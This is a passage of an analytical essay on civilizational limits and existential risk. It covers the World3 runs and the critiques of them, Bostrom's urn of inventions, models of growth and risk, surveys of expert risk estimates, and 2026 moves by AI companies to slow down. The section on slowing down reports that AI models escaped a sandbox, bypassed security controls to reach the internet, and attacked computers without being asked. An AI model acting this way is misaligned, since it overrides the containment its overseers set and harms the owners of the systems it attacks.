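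*The Limits to Growth* says that its runs are not predictions, but also that without major changes, growth "will certainly stop within the next century". Its forecast of a collapse afterward is more tentative, because World3 assumes that people behave during a collapse as they did during growth. The book calls this unlikely, and so treats each run as reliable only up to the point where growth ends.

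### How World3 works

Jay Forrester, an MIT engineer who had worked on automatic control, was the main architect of the modelling method, according to American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament*. The World3 model tracks five main stocks for the whole world: population, industrial capital, farmland, non-renewable resources and pollution. About a hundred causal links connect them.

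Two feedbacks drive growth. More people have more children, and more factories produce more output to invest in new factories. Other feedbacks slow it. A larger population has less food per person, which raises the death rate. Industry and farming cause pollution, which shortens lives and reduces harvests. People also want fewer children as they become richer, but only after a delay of a generation or two.

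Industry also uses up fuels and minerals, which become harder to extract as the best deposits run out. Graham Turner of CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, describes the model's rule for this in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (2008). The share of industrial capital used for extraction stays at 5% until nearly half the original stock is gone, then climbs steeply, reaching 60% when a quarter remains. That leaves 40% for everything else. Investment can no longer replace worn-out machines, and farms lose their supplies of fertilizer, pesticides and fuel.

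### Why delays cause overshoot

If growth slowed as soon as it neared a limit, it would follow a logistic curve and level off, but in World3 many signals of a limit arrive late. A pollutant may take 20 years to affect people's health, and a population can keep growing for up to 70 years after fertility drops below replacement.

Suppose something grows at a rate g and stops growing τ years after it passes its limit. It ends up at

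exp(gτ) times the limit

If the response to a limit is delayed by 20 years, a quantity growing 3% a year overshoots the limit by 82%, while one growing 0.5% a year overshoots by only 11%. The Club of Rome report compares this to driving, where a slow reaction is dangerous only at high speed.

A population that overshoots its limit could drift back to it and settle there. It collapses instead if the overshoot destroys part of what supports it, for example by eroding soil or using up fuel, because that lowers the limit.

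### What happens in each run

The standard run keeps the physical, economic and social relationships of 1900 to 1970 unchanged. It assumes that the resources left in 1970 would last 250 years at that year's rate of use, which *The Limits to Growth* describes as optimistic. Industry collapses when resource extraction takes too much of its capital. Population keeps rising at first, then falls as food and health services run short.

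The Limits to Growth then doubled the resources in the model. Industry grew for a few more years, until pollution caused the collapse instead. A rough calculation shows why doubling the resources gains so little time.

| Supply in 1970 (years at 1970 use) | Growth in use | Half the original stock left | A quarter left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 4% | 2014 | 2023 |
| 500 | 4% | 2029 | 2039 |
| 250 | 2% | 2031 | 2047 |

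At 4% growth, the industrial economy has only about a decade between the first steep rise in extraction costs and a crisis. Halving the growth rate delays the crisis longer than doubling the resources does.

The authors also tried adding technologies from 1975 onwards, with the doubled resources in place.

| Technologies added | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| Recycling that cuts resource use per unit of output to a quarter | Pollution |
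| The same, with pollution per unit of output also cut to a quarter | Food shortage |
| Both cuts, with doubled crop yields | Pollution |
| Both cuts, with perfect birth control | Food shortage, about 20 years later |
| All of these | Soil erosion, resource depletion and pollution together |

Even the last run stops growing before 2100. This result depends heavily on the model's assumption that each technological improvement happens once, while output keeps growing exponentially. At 4% annual growth, output quadruples in 35 years, which cancels a 75% cut in pollution per unit of output. If pollution per unit of output fell every year as fast as output rose, total pollution would stay constant. The Limits to Growth argues that this is unrealistic because removing pollution gets more expensive as less of it remains. At one sugar plant, removing all the organic waste from the water would have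 cost 100 times as much as removing 30%.

The stabilized run combines technology with limits on growth. It assumes that couples want two children and have perfect birth control, people prefer services to goods, and factories and machines last longer. Population and industrial output level off instead of collapsing. Each person gets $350 of industrial output a year, which is only part of their income. Foresight Institute's *Acolytes of neo-Malthusian Apocalypticism* ridicules the run for allowing so little. If the dollars are comparable, $350 is about 50% more than the 1970 world average of $230, though far below the American average of $1,600.

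The book gives no exact dates for the peaks, and its time axis is deliberately vague. Turner puts the collapse around the middle of this century in the standard run, and in the later part of the century in the run with all the technologies. Resilience, a website about sustainability, gives earlier dates for the standard run, with industrial output falling from the mid-2020s and population from the mid-2030s. The stabilized run has no collapse.

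### How well does the model fit later data?

Turner compared three of the runs with data for 1970 to 2000. He used population, birth and death rates, food energy per person, and the UN's index of industrial production. He measured services by electricity and literacy, resources by fossil fuels, and pollution by the rise in carbon dioxide since 1900.

The standard run fitted the data best. Its values for 2000 were within about 5% of the data for food and 15% for industrial output and pollution. Population was too low in the stabilized run, and food, industry and services were too high in the run with all the technologies.

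Gaya Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* (2021) used a 2005 version of World3 and added measures of human welfare and ecological footprint. Two runs matched observed data best: one with doubled resources, in which pollution causes a collapse, and one with comprehensive technology, in which decline comes only near the end of the century.

Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, used an algorithm to adjust 35 of the model's parameters to best fit the past 50 years. This reduced the average error by 18% compared with the standard run. Before any adjustment, the standard run fitted slightly better than the one with doubled resources, the opposite of Herrington's result. In the adjusted version, industrial output peaks at about the time of publication, and a collapse caused by resource depletion begins between 2024 and 2030.

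The better fit is less impressive than it sounds, because an algorithm with so many parameters to adjust and only eight data series to match can hardly fail to improve it. Some of the new values are also implausible. The share of working-age people in the labour force rises from 75% to 102%, and the delay before pollution takes effect rises from 20 years to 116. The fit for food gets worse, and the error for human welfare doubles.

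Nebel and colleagues warn that the date of the peak is unreliable. They also point out that human welfare, education and death rates had recently worsened, but this happened during the pandemic, which World3 doesn't represent.

Tests with data from 2025 and 2026 have so far been informal. A blog post, *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, adds motor-vehicle production to the recalibrated curve, but one industry can shrink while others grow. Another, *Limits to Growth Update*, reports an evaluation in which the decline comes later and more gradually. World population and energy use were both still rising in 2026. The recalibrated forecast's window runs to 2030, so it hasn't failed yet, but it will have if industrial output is still growing then.

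### Does a good fit support the forecast of collapse?

Nearly all the model's runs show growth until 2000, so a good fit up to that year is weak evidence of what happens after the peak. MasterResource, a free-market energy blog, compares the standard run's supporters to someone who forecasts that a ship will fall off a flat Earth after a week, and who treats an uneventful first five days as proof. Foresight Institute, a technology think tank, says Turner's data fit ordinary, slowing growth just as well.

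Turner replies that the parts of World3 affect each other so much that a serious mistake in one would cause visible errors in others. His own results weaken this argument, because birth and death rates both fell faster than in the standard run, but the two errors cancelled out and the forecast of total population was almost exactly right.

The variables that trigger the collapse are also the hardest to check. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Global Systems Today*, note that the available data don't allow an easy assessment of resources and persistent pollution. Turner estimated that between 76% and 91% of the original fossil fuels remained in 2000, depending on how much coal people will be willing to use. Even the lower figure is above the one in the standard run, but it would mean that extraction costs start to rise noticeably around 2030. Extraction costs may never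 rise noticeably if solar power or advanced nuclear reactors replace fossil fuels.

The effect of pollution is even less certain. In World3, pollution must reach 40 times its 1970 level before it cuts life expectancy by 10%. By 2000, Turner's measure of pollution had risen less than threefold, so the data don't test this part of the model.

The UN expects world population to peak in the 2080s because people are having fewer children, whereas in the standard run it falls because more people die. A fall in population this century therefore wouldn't by itself confirm the standard run. Better evidence for World3 would be an increasing share of capital going into mines and oil wells, followed by less food per person and a rising death rate.

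### Nordhaus's objections and the modellers' replies

In 1973 the economist William Nordhaus attacked Forrester's world model, a slightly earlier and simpler one than World3, as "measurement without data". He objected that it had no prices to encourage people to save scarce materials or find substitutes, that its technical progress was too slow, and that few of its relationships came from real data. These main criticisms apply to World3 too. Nordhaus returned to the subject in 1992, when the World3 modellers published an update, *Beyond the Limits*.

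The criticism about prices is partly right. World3 has no markets, although rising extraction costs have some of the same effects as rising prices. The Limits to Growth (Meadows, 1972) also describes a smaller model of chromium use, in which prices rise and users switch to other metals. Known reserves would last 400 years at constant use and 95 years if use grew exponentially. With rising prices, they last 125 years, and doubling the reserves extends this only to 145.

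Prices therefore only delay the problem while demand keeps growing. But running out of affordable chromium isn't a disaster if other metals can do the same job. World3 treats all resources as one stock, so its economy has nothing else to switch to. In *More on Limits to Growth*, the Foresight Institute argues that costs rise gradually because some deposits are only slightly harder to extract than others, which gives people time to adjust, so growth follows an S-curve.

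This is the strongest objection to the forecast of collapse. Its strength depends on whether costs rise gradually, as Foresight Institute expects, or as steeply as in World3. The MIT team based its cost curve partly on oil exploration in the United States, which is weak evidence for the costs of all resources worldwide.

Lomborg, in *Economic Growth and Its Critics*, thinks *The Limits to Growth* overlooked human resourcefulness. He points out that farmers use 1.5 billion hectares of arable land and another 2.7 billion are in reserve. The recalibrated model also includes about 4.2 billion hectares of potential farmland, but its population still collapses because farming depends on industry.

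The Club of Rome report defends its use of limited data by arguing that politicians already rely on incomplete information and intuition, whereas a written model at least exposes its assumptions to criticism. It also argues that the feedbacks matter more than the exact numbers, which may change when a collapse happens but not whether it does. Foresight Institute claims that changing just three parameters by 10% prevents the collapse. Both could be right, since a model can predict collapse under most changes to its parameters but not under a particular combination of them.

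The modellers responded to the complaint about technology in *Beyond the Limits*, where new technologies develop when conditions get worse instead of arriving on a date chosen in advance. They still thought that, without significant changes, collapse within a few decades was the most likely outcome. World3 is good evidence that rapid growth with slow reactions can lead to overshoot, but weak evidence that the world economy is about to collapse.

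### A race between deforestation and technology

A much simpler model reaches an even gloomier conclusion. Bologna and Aquino (2020), in *Deforestation and world population sustainability*, estimate that our civilization has less than a 10% chance of avoiding a catastrophic collapse. They adapted a model of Easter Island, whose people cut down their forests. Let N be the number of people and R the area of forest:

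dN/dt = rN(1 − N/(βR))

dR/dt = sR(1 − R/M) − aNR

Population grows by up to r = 1% a year, and each square kilometre of forest can support β people. The forest area R, now about 40 million square kilometres, regrows by up to s = 0.1% a year towards its original area M, 60 million square kilometres, while each person clears a fraction a of what remains. Population rises until it meets the falling limit βR, and then collapses. This peak is the model's "no-return point".

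In their model, civilization can survive only through technology, which they measure by energy use. They assume that energy use doubles every two years, the pace of Moore's law, except during random periods of economic stagnation, when it stops growing. Civilization survives if it controls power equal to the Sun's entire output before the no-return point.

With β = 170, which the authors consider most realistic, the no-return point comes in 2022. But 170 people on each of 40 million square kilometres makes only 6.8 billion. This version, the most pessimistic, has already failed because it has population peaking at about 6.1 billion around 2022, when the real number was about 8 billion.

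With β = 700, the no-return point comes after 130 years. By the paper's calculation, reaching the Sun's output takes 180 years on average if growth stops half the time. In the simulations, growth stops only about one year in five, which reduces the average to 113 years. The simulations also start from a more recent and larger population, so their no-return point comes earlier than 130 years. When the two times are this close, small changes in the assumptions can greatly change the chance of survival.

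The race makes little sense. Energy use grows by about 2% a year, not 41%, and at that rate reaching the Sun's output would take some 1,500 years. Planting trees, protecting forests and growing food on less land don't require that much power. The paper acknowledges that constant rates of deforestation and population growth are a rough approximation but argues that big changes are unlikely within a few decades, although world fertility has changed a great deal over similar periods. For these reasons, the 10% figure is almost useless as a guide to our real prospects.

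### Would an early peak be permanent?

If industrial civilization collapsed, rebuilding it might be harder than building it the first time. The astronomer Fred Hoyle argued in 1964 that intelligent life gets only one chance at advanced technology on any planet, because the first attempt uses up the coal, oil and rich ores that a second would need.

Survivors would have some advantages, however, including needing much less. If a collapse left a quarter of the resources in World3's standard run, equal to about 66 years of use at the 1970 rate, a society using a tenth as much would have enough for more than six centuries. Ruined cities would hold many metals in purer form than any ore. Water and wind power don't run out, and charcoal can replace coal in making iron. Lewis Dartnell, who has written about rebuilding technology from scratch, thinks a second industrial revolution without fossil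 fuels would be difficult but possible.

Survivors would also have books and examples of working machines, so they would know what was possible. Losing easily mined fuels would probably delay recovery, perhaps by centuries, but it is a weak reason to expect a permanent end to progress. A collapse that killed nearly everyone or destroyed most farmland would be much harder to recover from.

Technology could also stop improving without any collapse, if further advances required more resources than the Earth can supply. Experience curves give a rough way to judge this. For many products, cost falls by a constant percentage each time total production to date doubles:

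cost = C·X^(−b)

Here X is the total produced so far, C is a constant, and b measures how quickly producers learn. In 2013, Béla Nagy and colleagues compared forecasting rules on 62 technologies and found that this one worked best, though not by much.

World output to date equals less than a century of production at the present rate. If production continued at that rate for a million years, cumulative output would grow more than ten-thousandfold, or about 13 doublings. If costs fell by 20% with each doubling, they would end up at about 5% of today's level. Using the Earth's sunlight intensively could raise production roughly a thousandfold, which would add ten more doublings and bring costs down to about half a percent of today's level.

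Improvements on this scale could make industry in space affordable. The energy needed for a rocket launch costs far less than 1% of the launch price, so launches could become much cheaper. Industry in space could then use far more sunlight than reaches the Earth. Living things also suggest that present technology is far from its limits. Algae take hours or days to recover the energy needed to produce them, while solar panels take months or years.

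Extrapolating this far is very uncertain. Learning slows near physical limits, and part of the historical pattern exists because cheaper products sell better, not because producers learned by making more. The calculation also assumes that civilization survives for a million years with its knowledge intact, and that it can keep producing with sunlight and recycled materials after the rich ores are gone.

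If those conditions hold, Earth's resources look sufficient for much more progress, even without further economic growth. But progress would become very slow, because at constant production each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The first would take less than a century and the thirteenth hundreds of thousands of years, with technology still improving throughout.

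## Self-destruction by new technologies

Technology can keep improving for a million years only if civilization lasts that long, and one of its inventions might end it first. This risk depends on the hazard rate, the chance that a civilization will end in a given year if it has survived until then.

### How long can a civilization last at a constant risk?

If the hazard rate is a constant h, the chance of lasting t years is

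exp(−ht)

and the chance falls to one half after ln 2 / h years. At 0.1% a year, this takes about 690 years.

In 2020, Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six, as the philosopher David Thorstad notes in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022). An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. If the hazard rate h is constant over the century, it is about 0.18% a year, from exp(−100h) = 5/6.

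| Chance of ending per century | Hazard rate per year | Even odds of lasting | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 6,900 years | 90% |
| 9.5% | 0.1% | 690 years | 37% |
| 1 in 6 | 0.18% | 380 years | 16% |
| 1 in 2 | 0.69% | 100 years | 0.1% |

If energy use on Earth grows by 2% a year, waste heat would cause the planet to start losing its oceans after about 420 years. At Ord's rate, civilization would have a 46% chance of lasting that long. For a 50% chance of lasting a million years, long enough to settle the galaxy, it would need an average hazard rate of about 0.00007% a year.

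These figures assume that we know the hazard rate. Suppose instead that it is equally likely to be 0.18% or 0.001% a year. The average is about 0.09%, which would give a 0.01% chance of lasting 10,000 years. But the real chance is 45%, because civilization would very probably survive if the lower rate were correct. Uncertainty about the risk therefore makes a very long future more likely than it would be if we knew the risk was equal to the average.

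### Bostrom's urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (harmful or mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes the fact that we haven't drawn one yet to luck. We can't put a ball back, because we can't un-invent a technology.

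Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments can't reliably stop small groups from committing terrible crimes, and countries can't reliably cooperate to solve global problems. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too.

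Bostrom describes four kinds of vulnerability.

| Type | Source of the danger | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small groups can easily cause mass destruction | A nuclear bomb made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful states gain from using destructive weapons | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker almost unharmed |
| 2b | Many people gain from doing a little damage each | Greenhouse gases that warm the planet by 15 or 20 °C |
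| 0 | A technology has a hidden flaw | A physics experiment that accidentally destroys the Earth |

In Type 1, destruction can happen even if very few people want to cause it. If ten million people could each build a bomb that destroys a city, and one in a million of them did so each year, they would destroy about ten cities a year. In reality, a nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and only nine states have nuclear weapons.

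The hidden flaw has a partial precedent. Before the first nuclear test, scientists at Los Alamos worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculated correctly that it wouldn't. In 1954, they expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in the yield calculation rather than the one about the atmosphere.

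He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Such a collapse would be terrible, but the level of output before it would not necessarily be a permanent peak. An economy that lost half its output and then grew by 3% a year would return to its old level in about 23 years.

The urn gives a simple reason to think that progress raises the hazard rate. Suppose people make 1,000 important inventions a year and one in a million is a black ball. The hazard rate is then 0.1% a year, and civilization has even odds of lasting 690 years. If the annual number of inventions grows by 2% a year, it has even odds of lasting only 135 years. A growth explosion could produce the same number of inventions within a decade.

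However, how dangerous a technology is can depend on what other technologies a society has. An engineered virus is much less dangerous to a society that can make a vaccine in a week. Bostrom accepts that protective inventions can remove a vulnerability. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

If the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, civilization could try to stabilize itself by restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing far more effectively or building strong global governance. Bostrom sees limited promise in the first two. Stopping all invention would be nearly impossible, and permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Full protection against Type 1 vulnerabilities, where individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction, would require real-time surveillance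 of everyone in the world, which could help a bad government stay in power forever. Measures against particular dangers, such as tighter control of DNA synthesis, are therefore much more attractive where they are enough.

### Can faster growth make a civilization safer?

The urn leaves out lasting dangers. Nuclear arsenals, for example, are a risk every year they exist, even if nobody invents anything new. The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner call this "state risk" and the danger of developing new technologies "transition risk".

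Inventing a new technology carries a transition risk. If that risk is fixed for each invention, faster progress brings the danger forward without changing the total. Faster progress also reduces state risk, the risk of remaining at a dangerous level of technology, because a civilization spends less time at each level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), add that faster growth raises transition risk if the danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. The safest growth rate is then finite, but still above zero as long as there is any state risk.

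For example, suppose existing weapons carry a hazard of 0.1% a year until new technology makes them harmless. Suppose also that the yearly hazard from experiments rises with the square of their pace, and that the total hazard from experiments is 2.5/T if the work takes T years.

| Years taken | Total hazard from existing weapons | Total hazard from experiments | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
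| 10 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 23% |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 10% |
| 250 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.0025 | 63% |

A civilization can be too fast or too slow, and permanent stagnation is the worst choice because the old weapons eventually go off.

Growth may also help by making people richer. An extra dollar matters less to a rich person, who also has a better life to lose, so a richer society should give up more consumption for safety. Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, found that risk could then follow a Kuznets curve, rising at first and later falling as society gets richer. In that case, faster growth raises the danger at first but improves the chance of long-run survival.

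*The Economics of p(doom)* gives the hazard formula from this early version of the model, which the 2025 paper goes on to apply to advanced AI:

hazard rate = m·C^ε / H^β

Here C is consumption, H is safety spending and m is a constant. The exponents ε and β measure how strongly consumption raises the risk and how strongly safety spending lowers it. If C and H both grow tenfold, the hazard rate changes by a factor of 10^(ε−β), so it falls if β is greater than ε. If β is less than ε, safety spending has to grow faster than consumption just to keep the risk constant.

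The result therefore holds only if some state risk already exists, safety technology speeds up along with dangerous technology, and society turns its wealth into protection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that acceleration typically raises total risk only if policy fails badly enough or the acceleration itself adds enough danger. They are a little more cautious in their December 2025 abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025). There they write that the safest growth rate is "typically positive and may easily be high", which leaves open that growth could exceed that rate.

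An intelligence explosion could break these conditions, because it would speed up AI first, while the institutions meant to control it would change much more slowly. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019) also objects that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear each other, however rich they are. The Cold War supports this objection, since the two superpowers built up about 70,000 warheads when their citizens were richer than ever. The model is a good argument against stopping all progress, but a weak one for speeding up a particular dangerous technology.

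### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Even if faster growth raises the risk, people might accept some danger in return for higher incomes. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones asks how much. In his simple model, society chooses the number of years of AI use that maximizes the chance of survival times the benefit from consumption (Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance, 2023).

Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year and brings a 1% yearly risk of extinction. If a year of life is now worth six times what a person consumes in it, and the value of income rises with its logarithm, the society maximizes

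exp(−0.01T) × (6 + 0.1T)

where T is the number of years of use. The best choice is 40 years. Incomes rise about 55-fold, and the chance of extinction is 33%. This matches the example in The Digital Speaker's *AI*, in which people accept a one-in-three risk for a 50-fold gain. At a 2% yearly risk, the same society would never use AI at all.

The answer depends even more on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as people get richer. If the benefit from c times today's consumption is 7 − 1/c, it also starts at 6 but never exceeds 7. The best choice is then only four and a half years of AI, with a total risk of about 4%. Even an infinite income would justify a risk of at most one in seven.

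Jones also considers AI that cures diseases. Because such AI lowers people's risk of dying from other causes, it can justify accepting more danger. But the simple model leaves out future generations, who would lose everything in an extinction. Including them would make much smaller risks unacceptable.

Society could also wait until AI is safer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds this option to the model. After its author corrected a coding error in 2025, a pause turned out to be the best choice in some cases. Jones has since written about how much to spend on reducing the risk, according to the slides for *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025). US agencies value a statistical life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than annual US output per person.

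### Will the danger pass?

Many people who think the present danger is high also think that we are living through a "time of perils" and that the risk will soon fall to a very low level. Thorstad argues that their conclusions often depend on this assumption and that the evidence for it is weak.

If civilization has a 20% risk of ending each century, it can expect to last four more centuries. Removing all the risk for one century raises this to five. The gain would also be one century at any other constant risk. So a high risk doesn't by itself make one century of safety enormously valuable, because another danger will probably end civilization soon afterwards.

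The gain is much larger if the perils end soon and the later risk is tiny. If the risk stays at 20% a century for two more centuries and then falls to 0.1%, civilization can expect to last about 640 centuries. If it falls only to 5%, civilization can expect to last only 14. If the perils last ten centuries before the risk falls to 0.1%, the expected duration is about 110 centuries.

One reply is Aschenbrenner's model, in which a rich society spends enough on safety to escape the danger. But a comment on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* notes that this result assumes safety research lowers risk exponentially, and fast enough. These assumptions may hold for some threats, such as pandemics, where better vaccines and air filters would clearly help. They are much less obviously true for AI or war, where the threat can adapt to the defense.

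Another reply is that people will settle other worlds. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, suspects that humanity is doomed in the long run without "a real game-changer". If ten self-sufficient settlements each had an independent 20% risk of ending in a given century, the chance of all ten ending in that century would be about one in ten million. But if some danger, such as hostile AI, had a 1% chance of destroying all of them together, that chance would rise to about 1%. Settlements around distant stars would be harder to destroy together, but a civilization has to survive long enough to build them.

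Thorstad's objection is strong against anyone who assumes without argument that the danger will pass. But it doesn't show that the danger will continue, and a constant risk over thousands of years is also an assumption.

### How do experts rate the danger?

Published estimates of the risk of human extinction differ greatly. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median estimate of 19% by 2100. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, to debate the risks and give their own probabilities.

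| Source | AI | Engineered pathogens | Nuclear war | All causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | 5% | 2% | 1% | 19% |
| Ord, 2020 | 10% | 3% | 0.1% | 17% |
| Experts, 2022 | 3% | 1% | 0.6% | 6% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.4% | 0.01% | 0.07% | 1% |

(Ord's figures are for existential catastrophe over a hundred years, and the others are for extinction by 2100.)

A larger survey in 2023 covered 2,778 AI researchers. Their median estimate was a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control, and the mean was 14%. All these surveys predate the AI systems and accidents that have worried people most in 2026.

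*Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (Vanderbilt University, 2023) mentions another estimate, a one-in-two risk this century, but for the collapse of civilization rather than extinction. Nuclear war also looks much more dangerous if collapse counts, since it could kill billions of people without killing everyone.

Such numbers are weak evidence. Humanity has never gone extinct, so nobody can check these forecasts against past cases, and people who study a danger for a living may do so because they already think it is large. The superforecasters' records are for short-term questions, and both groups in the tournament expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad years later than it did. Our survival since 1945 is also weak evidence of how large the risk is, because civilization would have had an 86% chance of lasting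 these 81 years at Ord's rate, and a 44% chance even at 1% a year.

Most of the groups in the table consider AI at least as dangerous as pathogens and nuclear war, but the table doesn't justify much confidence in whether the total risk is 1% or 20%.

### Slowing down on purpose

Besides growing or collapsing, a civilization can deliberately slow a dangerous technology, which lowers its growth rate but not the level it has already reached. AI companies began to do this in 2026.

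*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an internal model bypassed security controls and gained internet access. The company said the September pause had a "real competitive cost" (*Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, NDTV Profit, 2026).

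By September 2026, researchers and industry leaders had been calling for slower AI development for months, including in a July open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is less than 1% of world output, far below Bostrom's threshold for devastation, but Amodei expected the possible damage to keep growing.

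Amodei proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because models are now capable enough that researchers can use them to learn how dangerous AI behaves.

On 30 November, Anthropic's CEO announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No security incident prompted the delay, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Smaller research projects continue, and Anthropic will wait longer if its safeguards aren't good enough by January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and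 related work and is moving more than 100 others.

Anthropic is also testing a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it won't use the model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that requires 60 to 90 days. A wait could matter a lot in an intelligence explosion because it stops the time between models from shrinking towards zero, so growth remains very fast but is no longer hyperbolic. In Ord's example of monthly models that each double software efficiency, efficiency rises 4,096-fold a year. Adding a 60-day wait reduces this to about 16-fold, and a 90-day wait to about eightfold. The real effect would be smaller, since companies could keep using older models during the wait or aim for a bigger gain from each new one.

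A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something closer to a plateau. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

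### The opposition to slowing

Some critics think the companies want to protect their own position. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that regulation would depend on evaluators with financial and personal ties to Anthropic, which had just gone public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), AI video company cofounder Brivael Le Pogam objects that Amodei explains how to control AI but not how to control the officials who could shut it down. These are good reasons to want evaluators independent of the companies and clear limits on the regulator's power, but they aren't evidence that the danger is small.

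Others think the plan is too weak. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the evaluators haven't received the full access companies promised, and that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether a pause would be desirable if everyone joined it.

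Competition is the most serious practical problem. By Amodei's account, American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. If one company waits six weeks, progress at the frontier may hardly slow.

A coordinated delay would add little risk from other dangers, even if AI would eventually remove them all. On Ord's figures, the risks other than AI total about 0.08% a year, so waiting two years adds about 0.15 percentage points of risk. The delay would make up for this if it cut the AI risk from his estimate of 10% to 9.85%. On the superforecasters' figures, it would have to cut the AI risk by about one twenty-fifth. Both are modest requirements for two years of safety research. The greater harm would be to people who die in the meantime of diseases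 that AI might have helped to cure.

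## Evidence from the silent sky and from our own place in history

Our own civilization hasn't ended, so its record can't show how long civilizations usually last, but older ones on other planets could. In 1964, Kardashev calculated that at 1% growth a year, our energy use would equal the Sun's output after 3,200 years and that of a hundred billion stars after 5,800. The speed of light rules out the second date, but a civilization could still spread through its galaxy in a small fraction of the galaxy's age. If growth on that scale were common, astronomers should be able to see it somewhere, but they haven't so far.

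### Drake's lifetime and Hanson's filter

In 1961, the astronomer Frank Drake wrote an equation for the number of civilizations in the Milky Way that we could detect. It multiplies the rate at which stars form by the fractions that go on to have planets, life, intelligence and detectable technology. If B is the resulting number of new civilizations per year, the equation becomes

N = B × L

where L is the average time for which a civilization stays detectable. If one appears every thousand years, there are 1,000 of them now if L is a million years, but probably none if L is 300. A small L doesn't have to mean extinction, because a civilization can also go quiet.

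We can infer little about L from the failure to pick up radio signals, since searches have covered only a tiny part of the possible frequencies, directions and times. The lack of visible expansion by other civilizations is more informative. In a 1998 essay, Robin Hanson described the path from lifeless matter to a civilization that spreads among the stars as a series of steps. Since nobody seems to have completed the path, at least one step must be extremely unlikely. Hanson called this obstacle the Great Filter.

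Our prospects depend on whether the filter is behind us or ahead. Suppose one star in a million produces a civilization like ours. The Milky Way's hundred billion stars would then have produced 100,000 of them. If none became visible, the chance that a civilization at our stage will do so is probably below 1 in 30,000. If only one star in a trillion gets as far as us, the filter is behind us and the silence is not evidence about our future. Bostrom hopes that probes find no life on Mars, because a second, independent origin of life so close to home would suggest that the early steps are easy.

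A filter ahead of us could be self-destruction or a peaceful plateau, and the sky would look empty in either case.

### What have infrared searches ruled out?

In 1960, the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested looking for waste heat. A civilization that surrounds its star with solar collectors, an arrangement now called a Dyson sphere, still has to get rid of the energy it uses. A complete shell around the Sun at the Earth's distance would settle at a temperature of

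T = (1,361 / 5.67 × 10^−8)^(1/4) ≈ 394 kelvin

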